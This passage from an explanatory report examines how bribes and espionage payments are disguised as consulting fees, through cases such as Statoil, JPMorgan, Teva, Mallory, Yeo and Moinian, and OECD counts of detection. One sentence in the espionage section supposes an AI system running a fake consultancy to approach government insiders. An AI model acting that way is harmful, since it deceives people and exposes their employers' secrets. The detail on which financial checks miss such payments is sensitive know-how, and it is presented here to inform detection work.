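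In June 2002 Statoil signed a consulting contract worth $15.2 million with Horton Investments, an offshore company. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2006), Statoil paid $200,000 that month and $5 million in January 2003. The Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of enforcement cases, lists the same two payments. Statoil never paid the remaining $10 million, which was due in ten yearly instalments.

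The official gave Statoil unpublished information about Iranian projects and showed its staff copies of competitors' bids. Statoil therefore received services for its payments, but no honest consultant could have provided them. The contract described the services only vaguely and did not name him. The SEC found that Statoil left out his name because it could have lost business in Iran if the relationship were disclosed.

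The contract's price was hard to justify as a fee for advice on one project. Statoil expected to make several million dollars in profit from its share of the South Pars gas field, apparently less than the full price. The fee made more sense if it also bought help with later projects, which the SEC thought could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Statoil's internal auditors noticed in March 2003 that the money had gone to a company the contract did not mention. The security department identified the real consultant and by June had reported strong signs of corruption. The chairman passed the matter to the chief executive, who suspended the payments but refused to end the contract. Statoil ended it only in September, four days after the Norwegian press revealed the contract.

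Statoil settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. But in a separate agreement with US prosecutors, it accepted responsibility for bribery and agreed to pay a $10.5 million penalty, according to Equinor (2006). Equinor's *Horton case closed* (2009) reported that the criminal case was dismissed after the company met the terms.

### Jobs and profits for relatives

JPMorgan's clients in Asia asked it to hire particular people, often their own children. Over seven years the bank took on about 200 such interns and employees, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Officials at more than twenty Chinese state-owned companies had referred 100 of them.

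The U.S. Department of Justice stated in a 2016 agreement with the bank's Hong Kong subsidiary that the recruits typically had the same titles and pay as other entry-level bankers. Many did minor work such as proofreading. When an executive asked whether one recruit was productive or "a photocopier", a colleague replied "Photocopier". Some recruits kept their jobs despite serious complaints. A deputy minister's son did so badly in his interviews that some managers called him the worst candidate they had seen, but the bank created a one-year post for him and later found him another.

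The best evidence was how the bank selected and tracked these recruits; an auditor would have learned very little from their salaries. In 2009 senior bankers reorganised the programme to favour candidates whose hiring could lead directly to business. An employee kept a spreadsheet of each recruit, the client who referred them and the revenue that followed. According to a presentation on the new programme, the sponsoring team would bear the cost as a marketing expense.

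In late 2009 an executive at a Chinese state-owned bank asked JPMorgan to find a young man a job in New York. A JPMorgan banker described him as the executive's nephew, though the two were not related. After the New York interviewers advised against hiring him, JPMorgan's Asian business created a post for him and paid for it from its own budget. JPMorgan then won a leading role in the Chinese bank's share sale and earned at least $23.8 million from it. A search for the bank executive's relatives would have missed the young man, but his father was an executive at a state energy company whose business JPMorgan also wanted.

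JPMorgan had a form that was supposed to catch such hires, on which bankers had to state what benefit they expected from each one. In December 2007 a banker admitted on the form that a hire would put JPMorgan in a better position to win business. Human resources and compliance staff had a colleague remove the admission, and the candidate started work the following March. Other forms had "No expected benefit" filled in before anyone considered the candidate. The bank therefore disclosed many of the hires to its own compliance staff, but with a false reason.

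A relative can also help hide a bribe by owning the business that receives it. In Russia, Teva let a group of companies repackage and distribute its drug Copaxone. A senior official ran the group, but his wife held the controlling shares and took no part in the business. The companies did real work, and Teva bribed the official through the high profit margins they earned on it. When one manager opposed a larger discount, a Teva executive in Russia called the discount "the cost of building a relationship" with the official.

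Executives at Teva's head office learned in September 2010 that the official headed the group. But when Teva's Russian staff sought compliance approval for the deal the next month, they named his wife as the owner and did not mention that he ran the business. The executive who had pushed for the deal was then put forward to lead the background checks. Teva made about $204 million in profit on the companies' sales to the Russian government. Teva ended the relationship in 2013, when the companies refused to comply with its checks.

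The case of Bob Menendez, a former US senator from New Jersey, involved similar payments within the United States. In July 2024 a jury convicted him of taking bribes that included gold bars and cash, and of acting as an agent of Egypt. Some of the money came as pay for a job given to Nadine Menendez, then his girlfriend and later his wife. Wael Hana, whose company certified halal meat for export to Egypt, paid her consulting company $30,000 in three cheques. Prosecutors said she did little or no work. The senator had pressed a US agriculture official to stop opposing the monopoly that Egypt had given Hana's company.

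Hana's lawyers argued that the job was genuine, but the same jury convicted him, and another jury convicted Nadine Menendez in April 2025. The jurors also had evidence of gold and cash, so the verdicts don't show that the job alone would have been enough to convict. In January 2025, a judge sentenced the former senator to 11 years in prison. He began serving the sentence that June while he appealed.

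### Why real work does not settle the question

Under the FCPA, prosecutors have to prove that the payer acted corruptly, but showing that the fee also bought something useful is not a complete defence. A doctor could give an excellent lecture for a device maker and still receive the fee in return for ordering its products. Paying tax on the fee doesn't prove it was legitimate either, because an official can declare a bribe as income and pay the full amount due. But if the official had told their employer about the payment, a prosecutor would find it harder to argue that the official and the payer had tried to hide it.

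A payment can be punished even if it does not influence any decision. Norway fined Statoil about $3 million under a law against trading in influence, which covers paying someone to use their influence over another person's decision. Statoil accepted the fine without admitting guilt. According to Energy News Bulletin, Einar Høgetveit, who led the police unit on the case, told reporters that it was irrelevant whether the money had affected decisions in Iran.

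US domestic law requires a closer link to an official decision. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held that arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not, by itself, an "official act" under the federal bribery statute. Pressing another official to make a particular decision can be an official act, so the senator's approach to the agriculture department mattered. An official who took a consulting fee only to make introductions would have a better defence.

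JPMorgan probably had the strongest defence of the companies described here, because it had paid the officials nothing. It had hired their relatives and friends at normal salaries, and banks commonly hire people with useful connections. Prosecutors responded with the bankers' emails, some of which described a hire as a "quid pro quo". The bank accepted the prosecutors' account and was not charged, so no judge had to decide whether an adult child's salary counts as something of value given to a parent.

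A defence lawyer could have pointed out that the emails using the words "quid pro quo" about particular hires concerned a private Chinese manufacturer and a private Taiwanese financial company, whose executives would not normally count as foreign officials. The evidence about state-owned clients was also strong, but less explicit. For example, a banker wrote that the supposed nephew's "uncle" had delivered the share sale.

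Teva could have argued that a foreign company needs local advice on drug registration, and that it had paid a modest fee under a written contract. Both points are also true of many honest consultants. But this consultant was also an official, and he received bonuses for registrations that his own agencies handled, which undermined the argument. Because Teva admitted the facts, no court tested it.

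Ferrera and Tilman can still contest the charges. Device makers lawfully pay doctors to train colleagues, so proof that the doctor had done useful training would help their defense. They would still need to explain the alleged emails in which training courses were described as fake and the doctor's pay was calculated per coil.

### Facts that a bank statement leaves out

The Ukrainian official's bank would have seen a drug company paying someone who knew about drugs. To suspect a bribe, it would have needed to know what he did at work and whether his decisions affected the company. His employer knew this but could not see his bank account. Teva knew about both the payments and his work, and had a reason to hide the connection. Comparing the dates of the bonuses and the registrations would have given an investigator a much better reason to ask questions than the size of the fee.

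A fee's formula can be even more informative. A company that wants advice might pay by the day or by the report, but it has no obvious reason to pay a hospital doctor €200 for each coil. Even in trades where success fees are common, a buyer's employee should not normally earn one from the seller. The formula may appear only in a contract or an email, in which case the bank would see only round sums.

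It also helps to find out who wanted to hire the person and why. JPMorgan's interviewers in New York assessed the supposed nephew as a potential banker and advised against hiring him, while colleagues trying to win the share sale kept pushing for him. Another test is whether the company would have paid the same person if they had held a different job. In 2006 an executive at Teva's Russian subsidiary warned that the next presidential election could change the Russian official's influence, which suggests that the official was not hired only to repackage drugs.

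All of this is harder when the payer wants general goodwill and has no particular decision in mind. JPMorgan kept the deputy minister's son on partly because his father had offered to help in whatever way he could, and prosecutors did not connect that hire to any one deal. In such cases there may be no bonus to match with a decision and no formula to find, so a duty to declare outside income and relatives' jobs is especially useful. An employer can check whether someone has declared a payment without deciding what the advice was worth or proving what the payer wanted in return. The declaration has to cover who controls the business as well as who owns it, or an arrangement like the Russian one could still go undeclared.

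## Spying cases in which government workers were paid as consultants

A company that bribes an official usually wants a contract or a permit, so an investigator can look for a decision that matches the payment. Intelligence services mostly pay for information, and some have presented the money as a consulting fee. In several recent US cases, Chinese intelligence officers or people working for them posed as recruiters, think tanks or consultancies and paid Americans in sensitive jobs. Several recipients held or had held security clearances, and some believed they were writing for an ordinary client. An AI system running a consultancy could approach insiders in a similar way, as an unfamiliar client.

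### Kevin Mallory and the Shanghai think tank

Kevin Mallory was a former covert CIA case officer who spoke fluent Mandarin. A Chinese headhunter contacted him about contract work in early 2017 and passed him on to a man who claimed to work for a think tank, according to Axios' *Ex-CIA officer found guilty of espionage* (2018). The man called himself Michael Yang and named the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences as his employer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Former CIA Officer of Espionage* states that Mallory met Yang in Shanghai that March and April and quickly concluded that Yang worked for Chinese intelligence.

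Mallory sold his contact classified defence information for $25,000. On 5 May he wrote to the contact, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). By then neither man can have thought of the arrangement as ordinary consulting, which had mainly served as a cover for introducing them.

The scheme began to fail when Mallory returned from Shanghai with $16,500 in undeclared cash, according to the Associated Press' *‘My object is to be paid’*. Travellers must declare amounts over $10,000 when they enter the United States. The phone his handlers had given him for secret messages also failed to delete the incriminating ones. He spoke to FBI agents voluntarily on 24 May, and they arrested him in June, only a few months after the headhunter's first message. A jury convicted him a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

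The cash may not have been the first warning about Mallory. Courthouse News Service reported that he contacted at least two former CIA colleagues after his first trip. His lawyers argued that he was a patriot who planned to lure his handlers so the agency could catch them. A less charitable explanation is that he wanted a defence ready in case investigators found out what he was selling. Either way, if a colleague had reported the contact, customs officers might already have had a reason to search him. This is speculation, but the possibility makes the case weaker evidence that routine cash checks catch spies.

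### Dickson Yeo and the fake consultancy

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean known as Dickson, recruited Americans and paid them on behalf of Chinese intelligence. He had been hired in much the same way. After he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015 as a doctoral student, people claiming to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. He refused to sign a contract with the Chinese army but kept working for the operatives for four to five years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, which Yeo agreed was accurate when he pleaded guilty in 2020.

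Around 2018, one of the operatives told Yeo to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. Yeo used the name of a prominent US consulting firm. According to what he later told investigators, more than 400 people sent résumés, and 90% of them were US military and government personnel with clearances.

The statement describes three Americans who wrote reports for him:

- A civilian who worked on the F-35B fighter programme for the US Air Force, and who held a high-level clearance, told Yeo that he had money troubles. He also gave Yeo information about what Japan's purchase of the aircraft would mean for the region. The statement does not give a price for his work.
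- An Army officer at the Pentagon answered the job advertisement. He wrote about how a US withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and Yeo paid $2,000 or more into his wife's bank account.
- A State Department employee, who was unhappy at work and also short of money, wrote about a serving member of the US cabinet for $1,000 or $2,000.

Yeo told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia, without mentioning the Chinese government. The State Department employee still had some idea that he was breaking a rule, since he feared losing his pension if his employer found out. A person deceived about who is paying can therefore still have a reason to hide the payment, which makes him less likely to ask for help when the requests change.

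One operative had promised Yeo more money if he could turn the Army officer into a permanent source. In November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States to tell the officer who the client was and to ask him for classified information. Law enforcement stopped Yeo at the airport, questioned him and eventually arrested him, so the Army officer never heard the request. Until then, his dealings with Yeo had consisted of friendly meetings and paid reports on foreign policy. Yeo received a 14-month sentence.

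### Shapour Moinian and the aviation recruiter

Shapour Moinian, a former Army helicopter pilot, worked in San Diego for a defence contractor that handled classified projects. In 2016 he exchanged messages with a supposed recruiter at a Chinese firm, LinkTek Technical Services, according to Army Times. She offered him consulting work for China's aviation industry. He met her in Hong Kong in March 2017, agreed to supply material on American aircraft and took between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Military Pilot Admits Acting as Paid Agent of China* (2022), he admitted in his plea agreement that he knew from that meeting on that the Chinese government employed or directed the people paying him.

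That September, Moinian handed over a thumb drive containing proprietary information from a US contractor at Shanghai airport. His contacts then paid him through his stepdaughter's bank account in South Korea. He told her the money was for consulting work overseas, and she sent it on to him in several transfers. In June 2019 he asked for $20,000 and said it was for a friend, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the charges. That August he collected about $22,000 more in cash in Hong Kong, which he and his wife smuggled home. The two cash payments totaled roughly $30,000, and the transfers added thousands more.

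Like other workers who need a clearance, Moinian had to fill in a background questionnaire. He did so in July 2017, four months after first taking cash, and again in March 2020. The questions covered almost exactly what he was doing, and he lied both times. He denied having close or continuing contact with foreign nationals and denied that one had offered him a job. On the second form, he also denied that a foreign national had asked him to work as a consultant.

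Moinian's false answers on the questionnaires helped convict him, although the questionnaires had not stopped him. He pleaded guilty to one count of acting as an agent of a foreign government and two of making false statements, and received 20 months in prison. The agent charge applies to someone who acts for a foreign government in the United States without notifying the Attorney General. Prosecutors must show that a foreign government was behind the work, but not that any secrets changed hands. For a false statement charge, they need only prove that the worker knowingly gave a false answer that mattered to the background check. The Justice Department did not disclose what first led investigators to Moinian.

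### New firms and dismissed federal workers

The number of suspected fake firms on the public record has grown sharply since early 2025, when the US government began dismissing large numbers of federal workers. In March 2025 Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, identified a group of consultancies and recruitment companies advertising to these workers. The first report, in The Japan Times (2025), described four companies with digital links such as overlapping websites and a shared server. The think tank traced the companies to a Chinese company, Smiao Intelligence, according to ASIS International's *DOGE Danger*. China's embassy in Washington said it knew of none of the companies.

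Lesser and a colleague later found a related set of firms, which they named the Foresight Network. One of its advertisements appeared in Colorado Springs, a city with several Space Force bases. Government Executive (2025) reported that most of the emails journalists sent to the addresses on the firms' websites bounced. The advertisements are good evidence that someone was trying to reach these workers, but they don't show that anyone took the money.

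In June 2026, the FBI seized 13 websites of fake consulting companies. Its affidavit lists seven unnamed people recruited by the sites' operators and alleges that the operators paid recruits in the United States from overseas accounts, according to Lybrand's *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*. The operators wanted papers on subjects such as Iran, the Israel-Palestine war and US relations with China, and pressed for inside information. It is unclear whether anyone gave them classified material. The affidavit describes the scheme as a conspiracy to bribe current and former public officials, among other crimes, so prosecutors treated fees for research reports as possible bribes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department, FBI Disable 13 Websites Backed by Suspected Chinese Agents* announced no arrests, and the operators denied that any foreign government was involved.

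A week before the seizures, the security services of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had issued a joint warning about such firms. Recruiters for Chinese military intelligence typically ask for a trial report first, then say the client needs more privileged information, according to the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*. They pay between a few hundred and several thousand dollars a report. Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) noted that Beijing has called such claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

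CNN then interviewed 12 people who had been approached by suspected fake firms. One of them, former Pentagon worker Wes Bryant, wrote a report for a supposed Malaysian think tank. He used only open sources and was paid $1,200, according to LB.ua's *CNN* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation. Former colleagues later told him that the think tank did not exist and that its representative had contacted other Pentagon workers. A recruiter offered another man, a consultant, up to $1,000 a report. He recorded a video call with her and gave the recording to the FBI.

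Official warnings often give much larger numbers, but those are counts of recruitment approaches. The European estimates in the table come from a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025).

| Number of people | What they did or experienced | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Took money and supplied information (Mallory and Moinian) | A jury verdict and a guilty plea |
| 3 | Wrote reports for Yeo | Facts agreed by Yeo and prosecutors |
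| 7 | Joined the 13 fake companies as recruits | FBI affidavit, not tested in court |
| more than 400 | Sent résumés to Yeo's company | Yeo's own account |
| more than 4,000 | French citizens whom Chinese operatives tried to contact online | French intelligence, 2019 |
| at least 10,000 | Germans targeted through LinkedIn | German intelligence, 2017 |
| more than 20,000 | Britons approached through LinkedIn | British intelligence estimate, 2023 |

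The rows cover different countries and years, so dividing one by another would not give a success rate. The large numbers show that approaching people online takes little effort. A recruiter can succeed even if nearly everyone ignores the message, and Yeo said that the networking site he used kept suggesting new people to contact.

Former workers are also harder to protect than current ones. Someone who has left government may no longer be continuously vetted and has no employer to whom they must declare a consulting job. Holden Triplett, a former counterintelligence director at the National Security Council, told CNN that such people may also lose access to information that would help them judge whether a company is real. He suggested that the government offer to check companies for them before they accept jobs, according to NDTV's *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To Get US Government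 Information*. Such checks would catch at least the clumsier firms, such as one whose website, since seized, carried testimonials from characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*.

### Smaller sums and fewer witnesses

The spying payments were much smaller than those for the Bonny Island contracts, where one agent received about $132 million. They were closer to Teva's payments to the Ukrainian health official, whose invoice worked out to $1,650 a month. The difference makes sense because even a small percentage of a $6 billion contract is a very large bribe. The price of a report or a file depends more on what the insider will accept, and several of these insiders accepted very little.

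Fewer people could have exposed the payments in the spying cases, too. Executives from four companies discussed the Bonny Island agents, and one of them eventually talked. Siemens's auditors and lawyers saw parts of its scheme. Yeo's operation also involved several people on the paying side (he met one operative about 25 times), but they were in China, where the FBI could not easily question them or demand their records. On the receiving side, Moinian's wife helped carry cash, and his stepdaughter moved money that he had described as consulting pay. Published accounts of Mallory's case do not mention anyone in the United States who helped him.

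The payments also bypassed the insiders' employers. At Siemens or Statoil, the false fee was in the company's own books, so an auditor could ask what it had paid for. But when someone else pays a defence contractor's engineer, the contractor has no invoice to examine. A foreign payer may hold the best evidence that the fee is false, while the employer sees only that the engineer has copied files or started travelling more.

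Messages were important evidence in both the spying and the bribery cases. Those on Mallory's phone were about as damaging as the emails at Siemens and JPMorgan, even though his handlers had supplied the phone to keep the messages secret.

### Would financial checks have caught them?

Financial monitoring has a mixed record at best among the five Americans described in the three prosecutions.

Checks for debt do fairly well at flagging workers like these. Prosecutors said Mallory was desperate for cash, and two of Yeo's three writers told him about money troubles, so a credit check might have picked up all three. But it would also flag many honest workers who are in debt, and it would miss other vulnerabilities. The Army officer had confided in Yeo about trauma from his tours in Afghanistan, which no credit report would reveal. Yeo's handlers advised him to ask possible recruits whether they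 had money problems, were unhappy at work or had children to support.

Checks for unexplained income look much weaker. Yeo's payments of one or two thousand dollars were far below the $10,000 gain that workers with the highest clearances must report, and one went to a spouse's account. A bank would have had little reason to question either payment. Moinian received well over $10,000 in cash in August 2019, but a reporting rule would have relied on him to disclose it, and he had already lied on a government form. The rest of his money came as transfers from a relative, which many families make. Mallory's cash would have appeared in bank records only if he had deposited it, and a check on his tax return would have come too late, because the FBI arrested him before the tax year ended.

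The only financial control that clearly worked was the border search, where officers could find banknotes that no database had recorded. It worked because Mallory had to carry the money home himself. Someone paid by an ordinary transfer from a US account would not face that search.

Banks send the US Treasury confidential reports on suspicious transactions, and the law bars them from telling the customer. Such a report could have started the inquiry into Moinian or Yeo without appearing in the public papers. So although nobody has publicly credited bank monitoring in these cases, they don't show that it failed.

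Checks on the client might have worked better in some of the later cases. Bryant's former colleagues established that his think tank did not exist, and Boston University told CNN it had no record of the researcher another recruiter claimed to be. The Five Eyes warning lists signs that a recipient can see more easily than an employer, such as a payment from someone with no clear connection to the company, or an offer of higher pay for non-public information. Looking up a company's name is not enough, though. Yeo had taken the name of a real consultancy, so an applicant would have had to ask that firm whether it was hiring.

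### What the court papers leave out

Three prosecutions are too few to show how often this kind of recruitment works. All three involved China and ended in detection, so they may mostly reflect the methods of Chinese intelligence, or perhaps of its less careful recruiters. Prosecutions also don't cover every detected case. The Five Eyes agencies say some of the people they identified lost their jobs or clearances, and a dismissal may never produce a public record.

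Prosecutors in spying cases also have more to hide than prosecutors in bribery cases, because an intercepted message or an informant in Beijing may still be useful after the trial. Yeo's statement says that it does not contain all the facts known to the two sides, and it goes straight from his plans for the Army officer to his arrest at the airport. His handlers had told him not to contact them from the United States because they feared the government would intercept the messages. They may have been right, but the statement does not explain how the officers at the airport knew to stop him.

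## Counts of concluded cases: how common intermediaries are, what bribes cost and how they come to light

A few prosecutions can show how a disguised payment worked, but not how common each disguise is. Several organisations and researchers have therefore compiled counts from many concluded bribery cases. These counts cover only bribery that was discovered and punished, so they are limited evidence about the rest.

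### Two OECD counts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose Anti-Bribery Convention is the main treaty against foreign bribery, has produced two counts of concluded cases. The larger one, OECD (2014), covers 427 cases concluded between February 1999, when the treaty took effect, and June 2014. It counts each punishment of a person or company as a separate case, so a scheme with several defendants appears several times. Of the 427 punishments, 263 were of individuals. Adding up the schemes that each country punished gives 207, but a scheme punished by two countries is counted twice in that total.

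The OECD counted only punishments for foreign bribery. It left out false accounting, money laundering, bribery between private parties and trading in influence, so the fine that Statoil paid in Norway over its Iranian consultant would not count. German prosecutors often charge foreign bribery as a different offence, such as breach of trust, and the OECD left out those cases too.

Intermediaries took part in 304 of the 427 cases, or 71%, although the OECD's summary gives the figure as 75%. No intermediary was involved in 14% of cases, and the OECD could not tell in the remaining 15%, so the true share for these cases is between 71% and 86%.

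Among the 304 cases with an intermediary, 41% used an agent, such as a broker or distributor, and 35% used a "corporate vehicle". Corporate vehicles therefore appeared in about a quarter of all 427 cases. This category includes ordinary subsidiaries and local consulting firms as well as offshore companies and companies whose beneficial owner was the official or the payer, so it isn't a count of shell companies. Lawyers made up 6% of the intermediaries, and officials' relatives made up 3%.

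The second count, the OECD's *Foreign Bribery and the Role of Intermediaries, Managers and Gender* (2020), covers 115 resolutions, all against companies, between January 2014 and June 2018. Intermediaries took part in 93 of them (81%), and in almost all of those the intermediary paid at least one bribe directly. The share probably didn't rise between the two counts, because the first count's 71% becomes about 84% when cases with unknown intermediary involvement are excluded.

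Accountants or auditors played a part in 40 of the 115 resolutions, whereas accountants made up only 1% of the intermediaries in the earlier count. Most of that difference probably arises because the 2020 study also counted "gatekeepers", whose job is to protect a company from misconduct but who failed to do so or helped hide the bribes. Most often they made the company's books look lawful, for example by approving the accounts without reservations. Dutch authorities found that the accounting firm KPMG had deliberately conducted an audit in a way that let a construction company conceal payments to foreign agents, and KPMG agreed to pay €7 million. An auditor's approval is therefore weaker evidence of honest accounts than it looks, at least when the auditor depends on the company for fees.

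### Where the figure of 90% comes from

Compliance firms quote a higher share for US cases. *The Extended Network*, an article by the consultancy Ankura, puts it at about 90% of FCPA enforcement cases since 1978. *Bribery Schemes Part 2*, by the compliance software seller Lextegrity, gives 92%, citing Stanford's FCPA Clearinghouse, but that figure is for the last ten years and for intermediaries on the sales side of a business. The two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

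Without a definition of "intermediary", it is hard to know what either percentage measures, since counting a company's own subsidiaries would raise the share. The share also depends on whether enforcement actions or bribery schemes are counted. The FCPA Clearinghouse's *2024 FCPA Year in Review* (2025) distinguishes an enforcement action, which the Justice Department or the SEC brings against a defendant, from a matter, which groups all the actions over one bribery scheme. The two agencies filed 26 actions in 2024, in ten matters. A scheme that used an agent and led to eight actions would add eight intermediary cases to a count of actions but only one to a count of matters.

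The share can also vary widely from year to year. Bishop and Leonard (2012), in *Third Parties*, found that alleged use of intermediaries rose from 42% of FCPA actions in 2005 to 100% in 2011. Part of that rise may reflect small numbers, since the OECD counted only ten punishments worldwide for 2005. It is safe to say that most punished foreign bribery went through an intermediary. The 90% figure is plausible under some definition, but it should be given with that definition.

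### What the bribes cost

The OECD knew both the size of the bribe and the value of the resulting business in 55 of its 427 cases. On average, the bribe came to 10.9% of the transaction's value and 34.5% of the profit.

A few bribes that were large relative to their transactions raise that average. In 29 of the 55 cases the bribe was less than 5% of the transaction, and those transactions were the largest, at $834 million on average. In eight cases the bribe was more than 25%. The typical bribe was therefore well below 10.9% of the contract, which fits the Siemens payments. The OECD also broke the percentages down by industry, from 21% in mining and oil to 2% in water supply. But the 55 cases were spread over 15 industries, fewer than four per industry on average, so a single contract could account for an industry's figure.

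The dollar totals are even more uneven. Bribes in the 224 cases with a known amount totaled $3.1 billion. The largest scheme, which must be Siemens's judging by the amount, accounted for $1.4 billion of that, and the smallest bribe was $13.17. Employees of state-owned companies received 80% of the money but were the recipients in only 27% of cases. Customs officers were the recipients in 11% of cases and received about 1% of the money.

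These figures exclude the intermediary's own share, which the OECD left for later research, so a disguised bribe may cost much more in total than the amount that reached the official.

### How the cases came to light

Companies or individuals reported themselves in 31% of the OECD's 427 cases. Police, customs and similar agencies started 13%, and another 13% emerged when countries helped each other with related criminal investigations. News coverage started 5%, and whistleblowers who went straight to the authorities started 2%. The OECD had no information on the source of 29% of cases.

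The 2% figure for whistleblowers understates how often people inside a company exposed a bribe. The OECD also looked at how companies first learned of the bribery in the 137 cases they reported themselves. Internal audits accounted for 31% of these, checks before a merger or purchase for 28%, and whistleblowers for 17%, or about 23 cases. Adding the nine or so cases in which whistleblowers went directly to the authorities brings the total to roughly 32 of the 427 cases, or about 7.5%. In one of these cases a chief executive did not respond to an audit report that recommended disclosure, and someone leaked the matter to the press.

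Banks' reports of suspicious transactions started only six of the 427 cases, and a tax audit started one. These counts give little evidence that financial monitoring is a good way to detect bribery. They are less informative about whether the reports helped later, because the OECD recorded only what first alerted the authorities. An investigator who already suspects a consultant may learn a lot from a bank report that nobody acted on when it arrived. Some of the cases with no known source may also have begun with a confidential report.

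The routes that brought the most cases to light depended on the company having auditors, a buyer or colleagues who might object. Small firms often lack all of these. Only 4% of the companies in the OECD's data were known to have fewer than 250 employees, while 60% were larger and the rest were of unknown size. Small firms may bribe foreign officials less because they do less business abroad, or they may escape notice more often.

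The cases are also old by the time anyone can count them. For the 42 punishments imposed in 2013, an average of 7.3 years had passed since the last criminal act. A count published today would mostly describe how people paid bribes several years ago.

### An estimate of the chance of being caught

Researchers can only try to estimate how many bribes went undetected. In *Foreign Bribery*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017) estimated that a bribe-paying company had a 6.4% chance of facing US enforcement action.

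The three economists studied 6,857 listed companies that had sales outside the United States at some point between 1975 and 2010. US authorities had acted against 108 of them for bribery. The economists used a statistical model to compare the 108 with the others and give every company a score for each year. Companies scored higher if they were larger, had more debt, spent more on research or did more business in corrupt countries.

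The economists then had to choose the score above which a company would count as a briber. A very low threshold would have picked out all 108 known bribers but also about 90% of the companies with no record of bribery. They chose the threshold that best balanced missing bribers against wrongly flagging other companies, and counted a company only if it scored above that threshold for five years in a row. This rule picked out 100 of the known bribers and 1,467 companies that had never faced action. If all 1,567 paid bribes, the authorities caught 6.4% of them.

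The weak point is the assumption that the other 1,467 companies were guilty. Karpoff and colleagues acknowledge that the model may identify companies that regulators pursue rather than companies that bribe. If half of the 1,467 were innocent and the model had missed no other bribers, the chance of being caught would be 12%. Other thresholds and scoring rules gave estimates from 1.9% to 7.5%. The model also correctly flagged 80% of the companies in a set of more recent cases. But those companies had been caught too, so the test cannot show whether the flagged companies with clean records were paying bribes.

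The estimate is also limited to the chance that a listed company with a bribery programme lasting years would ever face US action. It does not measure the chance that any single payment would come to light, or the risk to a private company that pays one person once.

The economists' conclusion about profit is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the exact chance of detection. Bribes averaged 0.58% of a company's stock market value and bought benefits worth 3.25%, so the recipients got less than a fifth of the gain. At the penalties of the time, the authorities would have had to catch more than half of all bribe-paying companies to make the average scheme's expected profit disappear. Companies that US authorities caught but did not also charge with financial fraud still made a slight profit after costs.

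*What Determines the Return to Bribery?*, a separate study of cases from around the world, estimated that the net value of a bribe was close to zero for the median company that was caught. It also found that each extra dollar of bribe was associated with $6 to $9 of extra company value. Larger contracts probably attract larger bribes, so this doesn't mean a company would get that return by paying a bigger bribe. Both studies measure the outcome for the company and don't count the harm to managers who go to prison. Karpoff and colleagues counted 31 people who received sentences averaging 15 months.

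### How US policy changes the record

The United States punished 128 of the 207 schemes in the OECD's country totals, and Germany, in second place, punished 26. US decisions about whom to pursue therefore shape much of the world's evidence on foreign bribery. According to *Pattern or Paranoia* (Luskin and Vuona, 2026), after the OECD treaty took effect, US prosecutors pursued foreign companies as well as American ones, sometimes over schemes with little connection to the United States. Siemens was one of the foreign companies they pursued.

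In 43% of the OECD's cases, the bribed official came from a country with a high or very high level of human development, a United Nations measure based on health, education and income. According to the World Economic Forum's *Who knows when bribes are paid?*, Patrick Moulette, then head of the OECD's anti-corruption division, warned that richer countries might simply detect more bribery because they have stronger laws.

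US enforcement was slowing before the government changed its policy in 2025. Companies disclosed 32 new FCPA investigations in 2016 but four in 2024, the fewest in ten years. On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to stop opening FCPA cases during a 180-day review and to re-examine those already under way. The FCPA Clearinghouse recorded no new enforcement actions in the first half of that year.

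The Justice Department issued new guidelines on 9 June 2025 directing prosecutors towards bribery that involves drug cartels and other international criminal groups, harms the prospects of US companies, threatens national security or amounts to serious misconduct. It also told prosecutors to concentrate on what individuals did. The department has resolved few corporate cases since then. Scoular's bribes fitted the new priorities because they benefited people linked to a cartel. Balt reported itself and avoided charges.

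If prosecutors keep to these priorities, a count made in 2030 may include more small payments in Latin America and fewer large consulting contracts than the OECD's did. Someone who didn't know about the guidelines could easily conclude that companies had changed how they pay bribes.

In the Atlanta consulate case, which brought the first charges under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act in November 2026, prosecutors have publicly charged only the receiving side. WilmerHale suggests several possible reasons. The company on the paying side may have cooperated or may still be charged, or prosecutors may have applied the FCPA's exception for routine acts or decided that the company fell outside the new priorities. The OECD counted only people and companies punished for paying bribes, so its count would exclude this scheme unless someone on the paying side is punished.

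Recent totals are also provisional, because some cases begin under seal. The Atlanta indictment is dated 1 September, but the court did not unseal it until 15 November. The Clearinghouse first reported 36 enforcement actions for 2020, but its review four years later lists 43. The low count for 2025 could rise in the same way, though a pause in opening new cases leaves fewer to unseal.

### Why the counts cannot rank disguises

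Suppose that half of 1,000 bribery schemes use shell companies and half pay the insider directly as a consultant. Investigators detect 10% of the shell company schemes but only 2% of the direct payments. The record then contains 50 shell company cases and 10 direct ones, so shell companies make up 83% of the record but only half of all schemes. This distortion, called a selection effect, arises because only detected schemes enter the record.

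All the numbers in the table are invented. In this example, a payer who copied the most common recorded method would choose the one that investigators detect five times as often. The payer couldn't learn this from the record alone, because other combinations of detection rates and numbers of real schemes would produce the same 60 cases.

| Detection rate, shell companies | Detection rate, direct payments | Real schemes, shell companies | Real schemes, direct payments | Recorded cases |
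|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 500 | 500 | 50 and 10 |
| 6% | 6% | 833 | 167 | 50 and 10 |
| 5% | 20% | 1,000 | 50 | 50 and 10 |

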